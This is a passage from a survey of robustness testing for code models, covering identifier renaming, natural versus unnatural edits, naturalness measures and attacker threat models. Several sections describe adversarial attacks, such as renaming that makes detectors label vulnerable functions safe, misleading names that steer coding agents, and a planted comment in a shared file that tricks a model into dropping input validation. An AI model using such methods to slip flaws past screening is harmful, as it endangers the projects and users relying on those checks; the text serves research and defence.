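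Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found in *When Names Disappear* that the effect of removing names depends on the task. They replaced the names in Python classes and had GPT-4o grade models' summaries against a reference. The score for GPT-4o's own summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. It recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but without the names it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. On competition programs, where the median variable name is about two characters long, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

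It is hard to call the Minesweeper summary a failure of robustness, because it was accurate, though incomplete, and the edit had deleted the words that identified the game. An expert might still have recognised Minesweeper from the rules, so part of the drop probably reflects weak understanding, but the score doesn't show how much is due to that and how much to the lost information.

Le and colleagues also found that renaming variables lowered accuracy on output prediction, where names shouldn't matter. On the competition programs, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was 80.2% with the original names, 75.5% with misleading names and 65.3% with placeholders such as `var1`. It was lowest, at 56.4%, with names that look almost identical. This suggests that some renamings lower accuracy because the variables are hard to tell apart, whatever the names mean.

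Another cause is memorization. Le and colleagues gave the models new inputs for the same programs and counted how often they answered with the output for the old input. Llama 4 Maverick did so on nine of the competition programs with their original names, five with lookalike names and three with misleading names. Familiar names apparently helped it recall an answer it had seen in training. A drop after renaming can therefore reflect an inflated original score as well as confusion caused by the new names.

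Shen and colleagues tested whether misleading names pull a model towards a particular wrong answer. They took the names from one function, put them into another, and asked models to choose between the descriptions of the two functions:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from the other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
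| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models hardly needed the names, yet wrong names misled them about a quarter of the time. In a separate code-completion test, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a function that computes how far numbers lie from their mean. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model completed it with code that counts even and odd numbers. Shen and colleagues paired the functions at random, so a few borrowed names may have suited the code, as `score` suits the pricing function, but such cases are unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

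Names mattered much less when the answer was easy to infer from the surrounding code. Shen and colleagues renamed only 317 Python variables whose types were clear from nearby lines. Accuracy at predicting the types changed by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. By contrast, in about half of all cases, Bielik and Vechev found an edit that broke the prediction. In one example, renaming `hex` to `color` made a model mistake text for a number. But they used small networks and searched for a harmful edit for up to 1,300 rounds, whereas Shen and colleagues tried one placeholder and one misleading name per variable.

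Together, the experiments suggest that models rely on names most when working out the answer from the code takes many steps. Casalnuovo and colleagues say the same of human readers. But people seem better at ignoring bad names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small language models with 50 computer-science undergraduates who had predicted the outputs of the same 20 functions. The students were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with meaningless ones and 38.0% with misleading ones. The strongest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8%, 64.2% and 51.8%. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, though with so few participants that may be chance. A model that is misled by a false name when predicting outputs therefore can't be excused on the grounds that a competent reader would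 be misled too.

Misleading names still affect newer systems. In the case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. *NameTrap* (2026) reports that deliberately chosen names influence coding agents more than random or neutral ones do.

Training a model to disregard names can make it worse on ordinary code. Shen and colleagues trained CodeT5, a small model, to summarise code whose names had been replaced with placeholders. Its score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 11.7 to 15.0 on misleadingly named code but fell from 22.6 to 20.9 on ordinary code. Most code has ordinary names, so for many users the loss would outweigh the gain.

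### Edits that should change the answer

A model can be perfectly invariant by ignoring its input. For example, a vulnerability detector that labels every function safe never changes its answer, whatever the edit. It can still score well when the test also requires correct answers. If 90% of the functions in a test are safe, the detector is right about every variant of those functions, so its worst-case robustness is 90%.

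Declining to answer has a similar effect. Bielik and Vechev let their models abstain, and they count a case as robust if the model either answers each variant correctly or abstains on it. A model that always abstained would score 100%. One of their models scored 99.98% while abstaining on about 70% of cases. They report the abstentions alongside the score because the score alone would be badly misleading.

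Testers therefore also need edits after which the old answer is wrong. *COSET* goes some way towards this with three classes of transformation:

- Semantics-preserving transformations include renaming variables, unrolling loops and removing dead code.
- Semantics-approximating transformations make minor changes, such as replacing the type `int` with `long`, or a library call with a close relative.
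- Semantics-changing transformations remove error handling or repair a bug.

These classes describe how an edit affects the program, but an edit can change the program without changing the correct answer. A bubble sort without its error handling is still a bubble sort. Wang and Christodorescu used the semantics-changing edits only to diagnose mistakes. For example, two classifiers mislabelled a function until the researchers deleted a check at its start.

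Their results also show that a model can be sensitive to edits that shouldn't affect its answer. Renaming variables changed between 5.4% and 8.4% of the predictions of the three classifiers that read source text. It changed none of the predictions of DyPro, which learns from records of programs running and does not depend on variable names. But DyPro was the most sensitive to bugs, because a small bug can change everything the program does afterwards. The other three could still recognise what the programmer had been trying to write.

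Maveli and colleagues test models on both edits that preserve a program's behaviour and edits that change it. In their benchmark, SeqCoBench, a model has to judge whether two Python programs are equivalent. For the equivalent pairs, they changed as much text as they could without changing behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or converting loops. Most of the non-equivalent pairs combine a program with a different one picked at random. For the rest, they changed as little text as possible but altered the behaviour, for instance by turning `a + b` into `a - b`. They left out edits to comments because comments are not part of a program's semantics.

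Each method's score is its average precision, which is high if the method ranks equivalent pairs above the rest. Since 42% of the test pairs are equivalent, a random ranking would score about 42. ChrF, a simple measure of shared character sequences, scored 55.3. Seven of the eight language models scored lower than ChrF, and the other, the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, scored 70.9. All eight were open models from 2023 and 2024, used without further training. A test with only behaviour-preserving edits could have missed the models' weakness, since a model that called every pair equivalent would have passed it.

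Other tasks allow similar tests. In output prediction, changing the last `+` of the pricing function to `-` changes the correct answer from 8 to 6. The same edit would change nothing if the tax were 0, so the tester has to run each variant to find the correct answer. For vulnerability detection, a tester can run a detector on a function before and after its security patch, as Risse and Böhme have done. For summarisation, a tester could use the renaming from prices to scores. If a model still describes the function as adding up prices and tax, its summary is probably based on the original function it saw in training rather than the edited code.

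## Edits that developers would make

Renaming `total` to `q7x2k9d4` doesn't change what the pricing function does or the correct answer in output prediction. But hardly any programmer would choose such a name, so some researchers would leave this edit out of robustness tests. They want tests to use only natural edits, which look like something a developer would write.

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues argue for this in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*. If a repair tool fails only on code that nobody writes, fixing the failure takes up its developers' time and hardly helps its users. They call such failures false alarms. They would prioritize compiler bugs the same way, putting those that ordinary code triggers ahead of those that only contrived code triggers.

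Another argument is that people read code before they accept it. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken coding conventions. An attacker who disguises a vulnerability with absurd names might never get it past review. *NatGVD* extends the argument to dead code, which analysis tools can also flag. The argument doesn't apply when nobody reviews the attacker's code.

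The first argument excludes rare edits, while the second excludes edits that a reviewer would notice. The Eclipse and Mozilla figure shows that the two can conflict, because developers had written the bad names that reviewers rejected. A model that checks code before review will process names like these, so by the first argument its test should include them.

### Three meanings of "natural"

An edit may be natural in the sense that readers would accept the result, that a developer would make the edit, or that developers make it often. An edit can be natural in one sense but not another, as the six edits to the pricing function show. Many reviewers would accept the `while` loop, but few Python programmers would write it when a `for` loop is shorter. A reviewer would probably ask for the unread assignment, `currency = "EUR"`, to be removed, but programmers leave such lines behind often enough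 that code-checking tools look for them.

The evidence a tester needs depends on whether an edit represents a change to existing code or a different way the code could have been written originally. Programmers rarely convert a working `for` loop into a `while` loop, but someone used to another language may well have written the `while` loop to begin with. To claim that a tool handles different programmers' styles, the tester needs to know how common each style is, whereas a claim that it handles a project's cleanup between versions requires knowing how often developers make each change.

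People may find an edit natural even if they would not make it themselves. *NatGVD* surveyed ten people with a background in computing, six of whom had more than ten years of development experience. They saw examples of the attack's edits, such as splitting a combined condition into two `if` statements. All ten found every kind of edit natural and would not be surprised to see it in a project. But four said they would not split conditions or turn `while` loops into `for` loops themselves, though they had seen others do so. One would not split assignments into steps but thought beginners might.

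All ten participants accepted these edits, but only six would have written all the conditions and loops that way. The survey therefore supports the claim that readers would accept the code more than it supports *NatGVD*'s own definition, which is about what an average developer might write. If participants have seen other people write such code, that shows it happens, but not how often. The participants also judged short examples. Splitting a condition in a real function can mean copying a large block of code, which might have looked worse to them.

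Neither this survey nor the rating studies below measured how often developers make each edit. Testers could estimate this from projects' version histories, but they would have to separate edits that preserve behaviour from other changes in the same commit and record the direction of each edit. Developers presumably replace `d` with `data` more often than the reverse, so a rule that shortens names could produce unusual edits even if renaming is common.

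### Ten developers and 1,098 edits

Le-Cong and colleagues first asked four senior developers what makes an edit natural, and three were unsure what the word meant. The researchers sorted the answers into 20 themes and then into four groups: coding convention, readability, appropriateness, and use of computing resources at runtime. They kept the first two because all four interviewees had raised them, and dropped the others because only one had. Under the resulting definition, an edit is unnatural if it makes the original code less readable or breaks its coding conventions.

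Next, they collected 18 transformations from earlier studies of method naming, clone detection and comment generation. They applied these to buggy methods in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and checked that each variant passed and failed the same tests as before. Ten developers with one to seven years' experience then rated the results, five to each edit. They saw the code before and after and said how far they agreed that the edit reduced readability or broke conventions. Even weak agreement with either statement counted as a vote for "unnatural". An edit needed four votes out of five to count as natural or unnatural:

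| What the edit changes | Edits | Natural | Unnatural | Raters split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 854 | 61.0% | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Expressions, such as `a < b` to `b > a` | 140 | 67.1% | 7.1% | 25.7% |
| Statements, such as `for` to `while` | 104 | 25.0% | 65.4% | 9.6% |
| All | 1,098 | 58.4% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and differ slightly from those in its text, including the 58.8% and 19.3% given earlier. The paper also gives two sample sizes. Its abstract and that of the journal version, which Le-Cong posted in *Accepted Paper by ACM TOSEM* (2025), both give 1,178 edits to 225 bugs. The body gives 1,098 edits to 220 bugs, and only that total matches the ratings. One table lists three categories that add up to 1,178 but gives their total as 1,098. The larger number is probably left over from an earlier draft.

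The raters disliked most changes to statements. One such edit swapped the two branches of an `if` statement. The original handled a simple case first and then the others, whereas the variant put the others first, inside a nested block. Four of the five raters found the variant harder to read. Some variable renamings failed because they broke a convention, such as changing `v` to `V`.

This seems to conflict with *NatGVD*, whose participants accepted changes to loops and conditions. The results may differ because *NatGVD* asked whether the code looked natural, while Le-Cong and colleagues asked whether an edit had made the code worse. A `while` loop can look natural and still be worse than the `for` loop it replaced. Developers often make code less readable, so excluding edits that make code worse also excludes some that developers really make.

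The overall figure of 58.4% depends heavily on which edits were included. More than three quarters of them changed names, using two fairly mild rules. One rule shortened a name to its first letter, and the other replaced it with a name that CodeBERT suggested to fit the context. No edits used random strings, and none added unused code, since every edit had to affect the buggy line. A test built on random names and unused code would probably contain a much larger share of unnatural edits.

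All five raters gave the same verdict on only 32.9% of the edits. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32. Le-Cong and colleagues consider this level of agreement acceptable for such a subjective judgement, and they set aside the disputed edits. The rating took about 60 hours and cost about $800, so few testers could repeat it for every new benchmark.

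### What happens to the scores

Le-Cong and colleagues ran seven repair tools on the edited bugs. They graded each tool's best patch as wrong, plausible (it passes the tests) or correct (it also passes a manual check). They counted any change of grade after an edit, for better or worse, as a prediction change. Natural edits caused 52.4% of these changes, unnatural edits 24.6%, and disputed edits the rest.

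The paper presents the 52.4% as a sign of how misleading the usual tests are, but natural edits made up only 58.4% of all edits, so they caused nearly a proportionate share of the changed results. Dividing each group's share of the changes by its share of the edits suggests that an unnatural edit was about 1.4 times as likely as a natural one to change the result. That difference is real, but the tools were also sensitive to edits that developers accept.

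Removing the unnatural and disputed edits reduced the measured damage by very different amounts. These are the relative drops in the number of bugs each tool repaired correctly:

| Repair tool | All edits | Natural edits only |
|---|---|---|
| Incoder | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Recoder | 14.0% | 6.5% |
| AlphaRepair | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| RepairLLaMA | 23.2% | 23.1% |
| SelfAPR | 25.5% | 22.5% |
| SequenceR | 31.4% | 29.7% |
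| RewardRepair | 35.6% | 28.6% |

Most of Incoder's apparent weakness disappears when only natural edits count. The result for RepairLLaMA, the most successful of the seven tools at repairing the original bugs, is the same either way. The most fragile tool is RewardRepair when all edits count and SequenceR when only natural ones do, but this reversal is not reliable, because both fell by 22.4% in a second comparison limited to the 204 bugs with at least one natural edit. The order of the other tools is nearly the same either way.

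Natural edits can still affect the choice between two tools. On those 204 bugs, RewardRepair correctly repaired 19.6% of the originals and Incoder 16.2%. After natural edits, RewardRepair scored 15.2% and Incoder 15.9%. RewardRepair lost its lead, but Incoder did not clearly overtake it, because the final gap is little more than one bug.

Some natural edits improved repairs. RepairLLaMA produced a better patch for 27 bugs after at least one natural edit, and a worse one for 35. In one case, Incoder could repair a bug only after the variable `ctxt` was renamed `context`. An edit that makes code clearer may make the task easier, so a test that uses only edits developers would welcome could understate how much a tool's performance drops when code gets messier.

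Le-Cong and colleagues also tested the claim about wasted effort directly, by training RepairLLaMA on extra examples with renamed variables. They ranked the renamings with an automatic measure of naturalness. Adding the most natural 20% raised the share of fixes that exactly matched the reference from 73.0% to 80.3%, while adding all of them reduced it to 61.0%. But the full set was five times as large and also included less natural renamings. The researchers suspect that repeated versions of the same bugs caused the decline. They did not test a randomly chosen 20%, which would have shown whether naturalness made the difference.

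### Attacks that choose plausible names

Researchers who design attacks had considered naturalness earlier. MHM, an attack from 2020, renames variables with random picks from a fixed list and keeps those that help to mislead the model. Yang and colleagues designed their attack, ALERT, to find names that suit the surrounding code. It uses CodeBERT or a related model to fill in the blank where a name stood, keeps the suggestions closest in meaning to the original, and searches among them for one that changes the output of the model under attack. In one C function, MHM changed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT changed it to `queue`.

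Four programmers rated the new variable names in 100 short C functions without knowing which attack had produced each one. They scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "the new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT averaged 3.95 and MHM 1.86, although the paper's introduction gives 2.18 for MHM. The statement combines naturalness and meaning, but a name such as `queue` might look natural in code about buffers and still not mean quite the same as the original.

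Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) used nearly the same procedure to rate their own attack, CODA, in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*. CODA finds training programs from the model's second most likely class, then copies their loop styles and variable names into the program under attack. In one example, CodeBERT correctly classified a sorting function with `for` loops and parameters called `a` and `n`. After CODA replaced these with the `while` loops and the names `t` and `len` from a palindrome checker, CodeBERT labelled the function "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence.

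The four raters in that study gave both CODA and ALERT about 4.5. Two years later, Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate more than 50,000 successful adversarial examples, including many from ALERT, and got a very different result:

| Raters | ALERT | A less careful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Four programmers (Yang and colleagues) | 3.95 | 1.86 (MHM) |
| Four programmers (Tian and colleagues) | about 4.5 | 2.94 (CARROT) |
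| GPT-4 (Mu and colleagues) | 1.94 | 1.16 (MHM) |

All three sets of raters preferred ALERT to the cruder attack, but they disagreed about whether ALERT's edits were natural. GPT-4 answered a stricter question, which included whether an experienced programmer would plausibly have chosen each name, and it rated different programs. The disagreement therefore does not show that people are more lenient than GPT-4. A naturalness score of about 4 out of 5 means little unless the reader knows what the raters were asked.

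In CODA, Tian and colleagues also assume that changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop does not affect naturalness, and they consider naturalness only for names. Ratings from the later study by Le-Cong and colleagues contradict this assumption, as developers found statement changes much less natural than renaming.

### Is there a price for looking natural?

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks on three models and three tasks. MHM succeeded in 57.83% of cases on average and ALERT in 20.32%. MHM and WIR-Random, which both pick names at random, had the two highest success rates, but their variants resembled the originals least. Du and colleagues conclude that attackers have to trade success against naturalness.

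Du and colleagues did not have people rate these variants, however. They measured the share of identifiers changed, the share of all tokens changed, the number of characters edited, and a similarity score computed by CodeBERT. These measures show how closely a variant resembles its original, not whether it looks like a developer's work. Changing `total` to `running_total` takes eight single-character edits, as does changing it to `q7x2k9d4`, a name a developer would be unlikely to choose.

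The same results also include an exception to the trade-off. An attack that changed loops, added log statements and inserted dead code succeeded least often, in 12.12% of cases, even though developers would probably find many of those edits unnatural.

Removing edits from a perturbation set can't increase the number of failures that a perfect search would find. But real searches miss many failures, so a better search of a smaller set can find more than a poor search of a larger one. CODA changed CodeBERT's answer on 73.0% of programs, averaged over five tasks, compared with 38.5% for ALERT and 42.9% for CARROT. Its naturalness rating equalled ALERT's. A low success rate for a natural attack may therefore be due to a weak search as much as to a robust model.

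### Measuring surprise

Since ratings are slow and expensive, researchers have looked for an automatic measure. Most use cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of code. The idea goes back to Hindle and colleagues, who showed in 2012 that code is repetitive and predictable, even more so than English. If the code consists of n tokens (words and symbols) t₁ to tₙ, and the language model gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it, the cross-entropy is

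$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

For example, if three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprise in bits would be 1, 2 and 3, and the cross-entropy would be 2. Lower values mean more predictable code. Mu and colleagues cite research that found developers systematically prefer the more predictable of several equivalent versions, which gives some reason to expect predictability to match developers' taste. But this preference doesn't show how often developers replace one version with another.

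Cross-entropy, used directly, failed to identify the edits that developers had called unnatural. Le-Cong and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unnatural edit has a higher cross-entropy than a randomly chosen natural one. The AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for the four language models they tried, while guessing gives 0.5. One edit barely changes the cross-entropy of a whole method, so the score mostly reflected how predictable the method was before the edit.

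They therefore measured the relative change from the original program b to the variant b′:

$$\text{RNC} = \frac{H(b') - H(b)}{H(b)}$$

Relative naturalness change (RNC) measures how much an edit changes the code's cross-entropy under a language model, relative to its original value. If an edit raises the cross-entropy from 2.0 to 2.2, the RNC is 0.1. The AUC for separating natural from unnatural edits was 0.70 with Code Llama as the language model and between 0.55 and 0.66 with the other three. Even with Code Llama, RNC rates an unnatural edit as more natural than a natural one about 30% of the time. A tester could use RNC to decide which edits people should look at first, but filtering by RNC alone would keep many edits that developers dislike and remove many that they accept.

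Because cross-entropy is averaged over tokens, it also rises less when a strange name appears in a longer function. If the name adds 12 bits of surprise in total, cross-entropy rises by 0.4 bits per token in a function of 30 tokens, but by only 0.04 in one of 300. A reviewer would object to the name in either function, and taking the relative change doesn't correct for length.

Mistakes also affect cross-entropy. Earlier researchers found that buggy code is less predictable than correct code and becomes more predictable once fixed. In *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier measures of predictability score each line separately and so miss problems that involve several lines. For example, a program may set an object to null and use it a few lines later, which causes a crash even though each line is ordinary. Their measure follows the dependencies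 between lines. Among the 20% of lines ranked most suspicious, it found between 14% and 40% more buggy lines than the older measures did.

That is useful for finding bugs, but it makes the measure harder to interpret in a robustness test. Developers often write null-pointer bugs, so code that is unnatural by this measure can still be typical of what people write. The researchers also tested whether the measure could separate natural from unnatural code, but they made the unnatural examples by applying transformation rules to ordinary code. Success on that test shows that the measure can detect code changed by those rules, but a developer might have accepted some of that code.

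### Rewording a request

When a model writes code from an English description, testers can also edit the description, as the ReCode benchmark and Chen and colleagues do. The edits people find acceptable and the edits they often make differ even more in descriptions than in code. For example, typing "itme" for "item" in "the sum of the item prices plus tax" is an obvious error, but such slips are common. In code, a misspelled variable usually causes an error that the programmer has to fix, but a user can send a misspelled request without correcting it. A test that allowed only well-written prompts would therefore leave out much of what models receive.

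Checking that a reworded request still means the same thing is also harder. Rewording the pricing task as "Add tax to each item's price and return the sum" changes the correct answer, even though it sounds like a paraphrase. For two items priced 3 and 4, with a tax of 1, the result is 9 instead of 8. Testers can look for such differences in an edited program by running it, but someone has to read a reworded request and decide whether the old tests still fit. If they don't, a model that follows the new request exactly will fail those tests.

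### Whose habits count

The most common objection to a naturalness requirement is that naturalness is subjective. *NatGVD* concedes this, and Le-Cong and colleagues' raters disagreed on more than a fifth of the edits. The requirement can still be useful, since almost everyone would find `subtotal` more natural than `q7x2k9d4`. But a score on "natural edits" depends on which edits the tester counts as natural, so a tester who excludes the disputed ones should report the score with and without them.

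Conventions also differ between projects. One developer whom Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed thought code should above all be "consistent with the rest of the code". The variable name `ctxt`, for example, suits a project that abbreviates names but not one that spells them out. Raters who see only a single method may miss such inconsistencies, so the researchers also showed theirs the surrounding file and project. A language model trained on thousands of projects will tend to favor whatever is common across them, even where a particular team does something else.

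Typical code is also changing as AI systems write a larger share of it. If coding assistants favour long descriptive names and a comment on every step, such code will become common whether or not human developers like it. A standard based on what an average developer would write could then exclude much of the code that models have to handle. An automatic measure has the opposite bias, because a language model is likely to assign high probability to the output of similar models. Le-Cong and colleagues got their best results with Code Llama, which dates from 2023, so their measure reflects the style of the code that model was trained on. Testers who rely on ratings or language models of that age would need to check them against recent code before using them to judge which edits are natural now.

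## Edits that an attacker could make

The perturbation set for a security test must reflect a particular attacker's goals and capabilities. An attacker chooses edits deliberately, so it doesn't matter how rarely developers make them. Requiring natural edits makes sense when the edits come from developers' ordinary work.

### Why the attacker needs a motive

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines more than fifty papers on defending models, mostly image classifiers, against small changes to their inputs. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a random input and may alter it only slightly. Many gave security as the reason for the work, but few described anyone who would have to attack a system that way. Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers who study a set of rules for attackers for security reasons should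 give at least one convincing example of an attacker bound by those rules. They couldn't find a convincing example of an attacker limited to changes that no person can detect.

Several papers describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

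An attacker may not need to alter anything. They can submit an ordinary input and hope that the model gets it wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Any model that makes mistakes is vulnerable to this, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes the attack easier.

### How much freedom an attacker has

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by what they can submit:

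| Class | Where the attacker starts | What the result must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | An input they did not choose | Nobody can tell it from the original | No convincing one found |
| Content-preserving change | An input they did not choose | The content is still there | Illegally streaming a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anywhere | It looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face scanner while guards watch |
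| Content-constrained input | Anywhere | It carries some required content or does some job | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anywhere | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The boxing match shows why an attacker can often make large, obvious changes. The pirate has to fool a filter that looks for copyrighted video, but the viewers also want the video to get past the filter and will put up with a badly cropped picture. Malware authors have even more freedom, since they can write their program however they like as long as it does its damage.

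Most robustness tests for code models assume that the attacker makes a content-preserving change to a given program. This matches a real attack only if the attacker has to use a particular program, as the tester has to use one from a benchmark.

### Four constraints on edits to programs

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four constraints that anyone designing an attack on real objects, such as programs, should state. If z is the original and z′ the variant, the constraints are:

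- Available transformations: the attacker produces z′ from z using only a stated set of transformations, for instance ones that add code but never remove it.
- Preserved semantics: z and z′ give the same result on every test in a stated set.
- Plausibility: z′ passes a stated set of checks, usually by people, of whether it looks like a genuine example of its kind.
- Robustness to preprocessing: A(z′) = z′ for every automatic clean-up step A in a stated set, such as a tool that deletes dead code.

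Their condition on semantics is looser than observational equivalence. That suits attackers, who may care about only part of what a program does. A malware author's tests might check only that the malicious part still works.

Pierazzi and colleagues applied the constraints to their own attack on two Android malware detectors, using about 170,000 apps. They added code from harmless apps to malicious ones. The added code never ran, but a dead-code remover would not delete it. Except where their software crashed, they produced a variant that escaped detection for every malicious app the detectors had caught. Their evidence was weaker for plausibility, which by their definition means that a human analyst should take the app for a real one. They argued that the altered apps were plausible because the added code came from real apps, and they checked that the altered apps installed and ran, but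 they did not ask any analysts.

### A plagiarist, a disguised author and a flawed patch

These constraints lead to different perturbation sets for different attackers, even when all of them edit source code:

| | Plagiarist | Author hiding their style | Submitter of flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Someone else's program | Their own program, or none | None needed |
| What must survive | Enough behaviour to earn the mark | The job the program does | The flaw, plus whatever gets the code accepted |
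| Error they want from the model | "Not copied" | Any other author's name | "Safe" |
| Who may read the result | A teacher | Possibly nobody | A reviewer |

Suppose a student copies the pricing function and wants a clone detector to miss it. The student has to start from someone else's program, because writing a new one would not be plagiarism. But the copy doesn't have to behave identically. The `while` loop version, which fails on generators, will still earn the mark if the teacher's tests only pass lists, and the correct answer for the detector is still "copied". The copy may not have to look plausible either, because if the teacher reads only the submissions that the detector flags, nobody will read one that gets past it.

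An author may have a good reason to hide their style. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, warn that authorship tools could expose whistleblowers and people who contribute to projects under a pseudonym. Such an author can write a new program in an unfamiliar style, so there is no original to compare it with. They can also disguise an existing program, and can reword its error messages or add a feature as long as it still does its job. The disguise usually succeeds if the model names anyone else. Framing a particular colleague is harder because the model has to name that colleague. The code can look odd unless a reader would treat the oddness as a sign of disguise.

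The submitter of flawed code wants to get a vulnerability into a project that uses a model to screen contributions. Like a malware author, this person can write new code around the flaw, and can also choose which flaw to use. The code only has to contain a vulnerability, so a tester who only makes semantics-preserving edits to known vulnerable functions covers a small part of the threat. A human reviewer limits this freedom, because odd-looking code, such as a function full of random names, would invite questions. The two lines that someone added to the Linux code in 2003 looked like an ordinary check. If the project accepts whatever the model passes, the submitter doesn't have to worry about how the code looks to a person.

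Testing against an attacker who writes code from scratch is harder. A tester who edits a vulnerable function without changing its behaviour can usually keep the label "vulnerable", but has to establish separately that a flaw in a newly written function is real. This difference probably explains some of the popularity of small edits, but it is not evidence that attackers are limited to them.

### Edits that a clean-up step erases

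Many systems tidy code before a model receives it. A formatter standardises the spacing, for example, and a comment stripper deletes the comments. Suppose that the clean-up step A turns the original and the variant into the same text:

$$A(z') = A(z)$$

The model then receives the same input with or without the edit, so any difference in its answers comes from randomness in how it responds. A test that skips the clean-up might still record a failure, but no attacker could exploit that failure in the complete system. For this reason, Quiring and colleagues' attack on authorship tools, which Pierazzi and colleagues analyse, doesn't change layout, including the choice between tabs and spaces.

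Of the six edits to the pricing function, a comment stripper erases the false comment, and a dead-code remover erases `currency = "EUR"`. A tool that replaces local names with numbered placeholders erases both the sensible rename and the random one. None of these three tools erases the operand swap or the `while` loop. A formatter that only adjusts spacing erases none of the six edits.

The condition A(z′) = A(z) excludes fewer edits than the formal rule, which excludes any variant that the clean-up step changes at all. For example, the formal rule would exclude a variant with a new loop and one stray space because a formatter removes the space, even though the formatter leaves the loop in place and the loop might be what causes the model's error.

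Testers should exclude an edit from the perturbation set only if the system under test performs the clean-up that would undo it. Coding agents, for instance, usually read files with the comments still in them. Clean-up can also make a model less accurate, because comments and names often help it. A developer who relies on clean-up should measure the model's accuracy on ordinary code after clean-up as well as its resistance to edits.

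### What recent papers assume and what they test

Recent studies of code models often include a threat model, but their experiments don't always test the attacker it describes.

The mismatch is largest in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. Its adversary looks for prompts that make a model write code with security holes, functional errors or departures from the specification. The experiments measure only whether the model's first answer passes functional tests, and the researchers left out the security part of their training data because they were studying functional robustness. They also applied nine preset changes to English prompts, including typos, synonyms and a switch to the future tense, rather than searching for harmful wordings.

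That study also doesn't explain how an attacker would control the prompt. The person asking for code normally writes it and has no reason to sabotage their own request. Training on altered prompts usually reduced the relative loss in performance by around 4% to 6%, while lowering the success rate on unaltered prompts by around 1% to 3%. These results are useful evidence about messy prompts but weaker evidence about an adversary, because the researchers used the same nine kinds of change for training and testing. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker must commit to a method first, since the defender can train on examples of it.

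Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) did measure security in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* They tested three methods for getting language models to write secure code, against an adversary who can only send queries and wants insecure output. After they rewrote comments or added dead code, only 3% to 17% of outputs were both secure and functional. But the rest include secure code that doesn't work, which lowers this share without helping the adversary. The share is therefore a better guide to what a user would receive than to whether the adversary succeeded.

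Tessa and colleagues describe their edits as changes that developers might make by accident or attackers on purpose. For some edits, the right answer depends on who made them. One edit turns a comment such as "validate inputs" into "disable input validation". If the user wrote that comment, a model that omits the validation is following instructions. If an attacker planted it in a shared file, such a model has been tricked into doing something the user never asked for.

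Duan and colleagues make more careful claims about Strike, their search tool. They present the work as controlled robustness testing on an offline benchmark where the tester already knows the correct labels, and they do not claim to evade a real service. Their main score counts errors in both directions. Strike made CodeBERT label 99.23% of 905 vulnerable functions as safe and 98.50% of 837 safe functions as vulnerable. Someone submitting flawed code would benefit only from the errors on vulnerable functions, though the two rates are almost the same here.

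The accuracy before any attack matters more. CodeBERT classified only 63.76% of the test functions correctly. The attack success rate excludes the other 36%, which the model misclassifies without any edit. Unless nearly all of those errors were false alarms, someone with several flawed functions to choose from would probably have one that the model already misses. Submitting that function unedited, known as the test set attack, would work even if the model were resistant to renaming.

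Studies also check plausibility in ways that only partly fit the attacker's situation. Duan and colleagues had 12 experienced programmers rate 330 pairs of programs for naturalness and for similarity to the original. Naturalness matters to someone submitting flawed code, who has to get it past a reviewer, but similarity is irrelevant when the function is new, because the reviewer has no original to compare it with.

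Dipongkor and colleagues considered a code author trying to avoid identification. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises with automatic tests, using 28 instructions. Only 41.85% of the 114,016 variants passed the site's tests, and 35,498 remained after further checks that GPT-4o had made the requested change and no others. The failed tests would matter little to a real author, who could run the tests and keep a version that worked.

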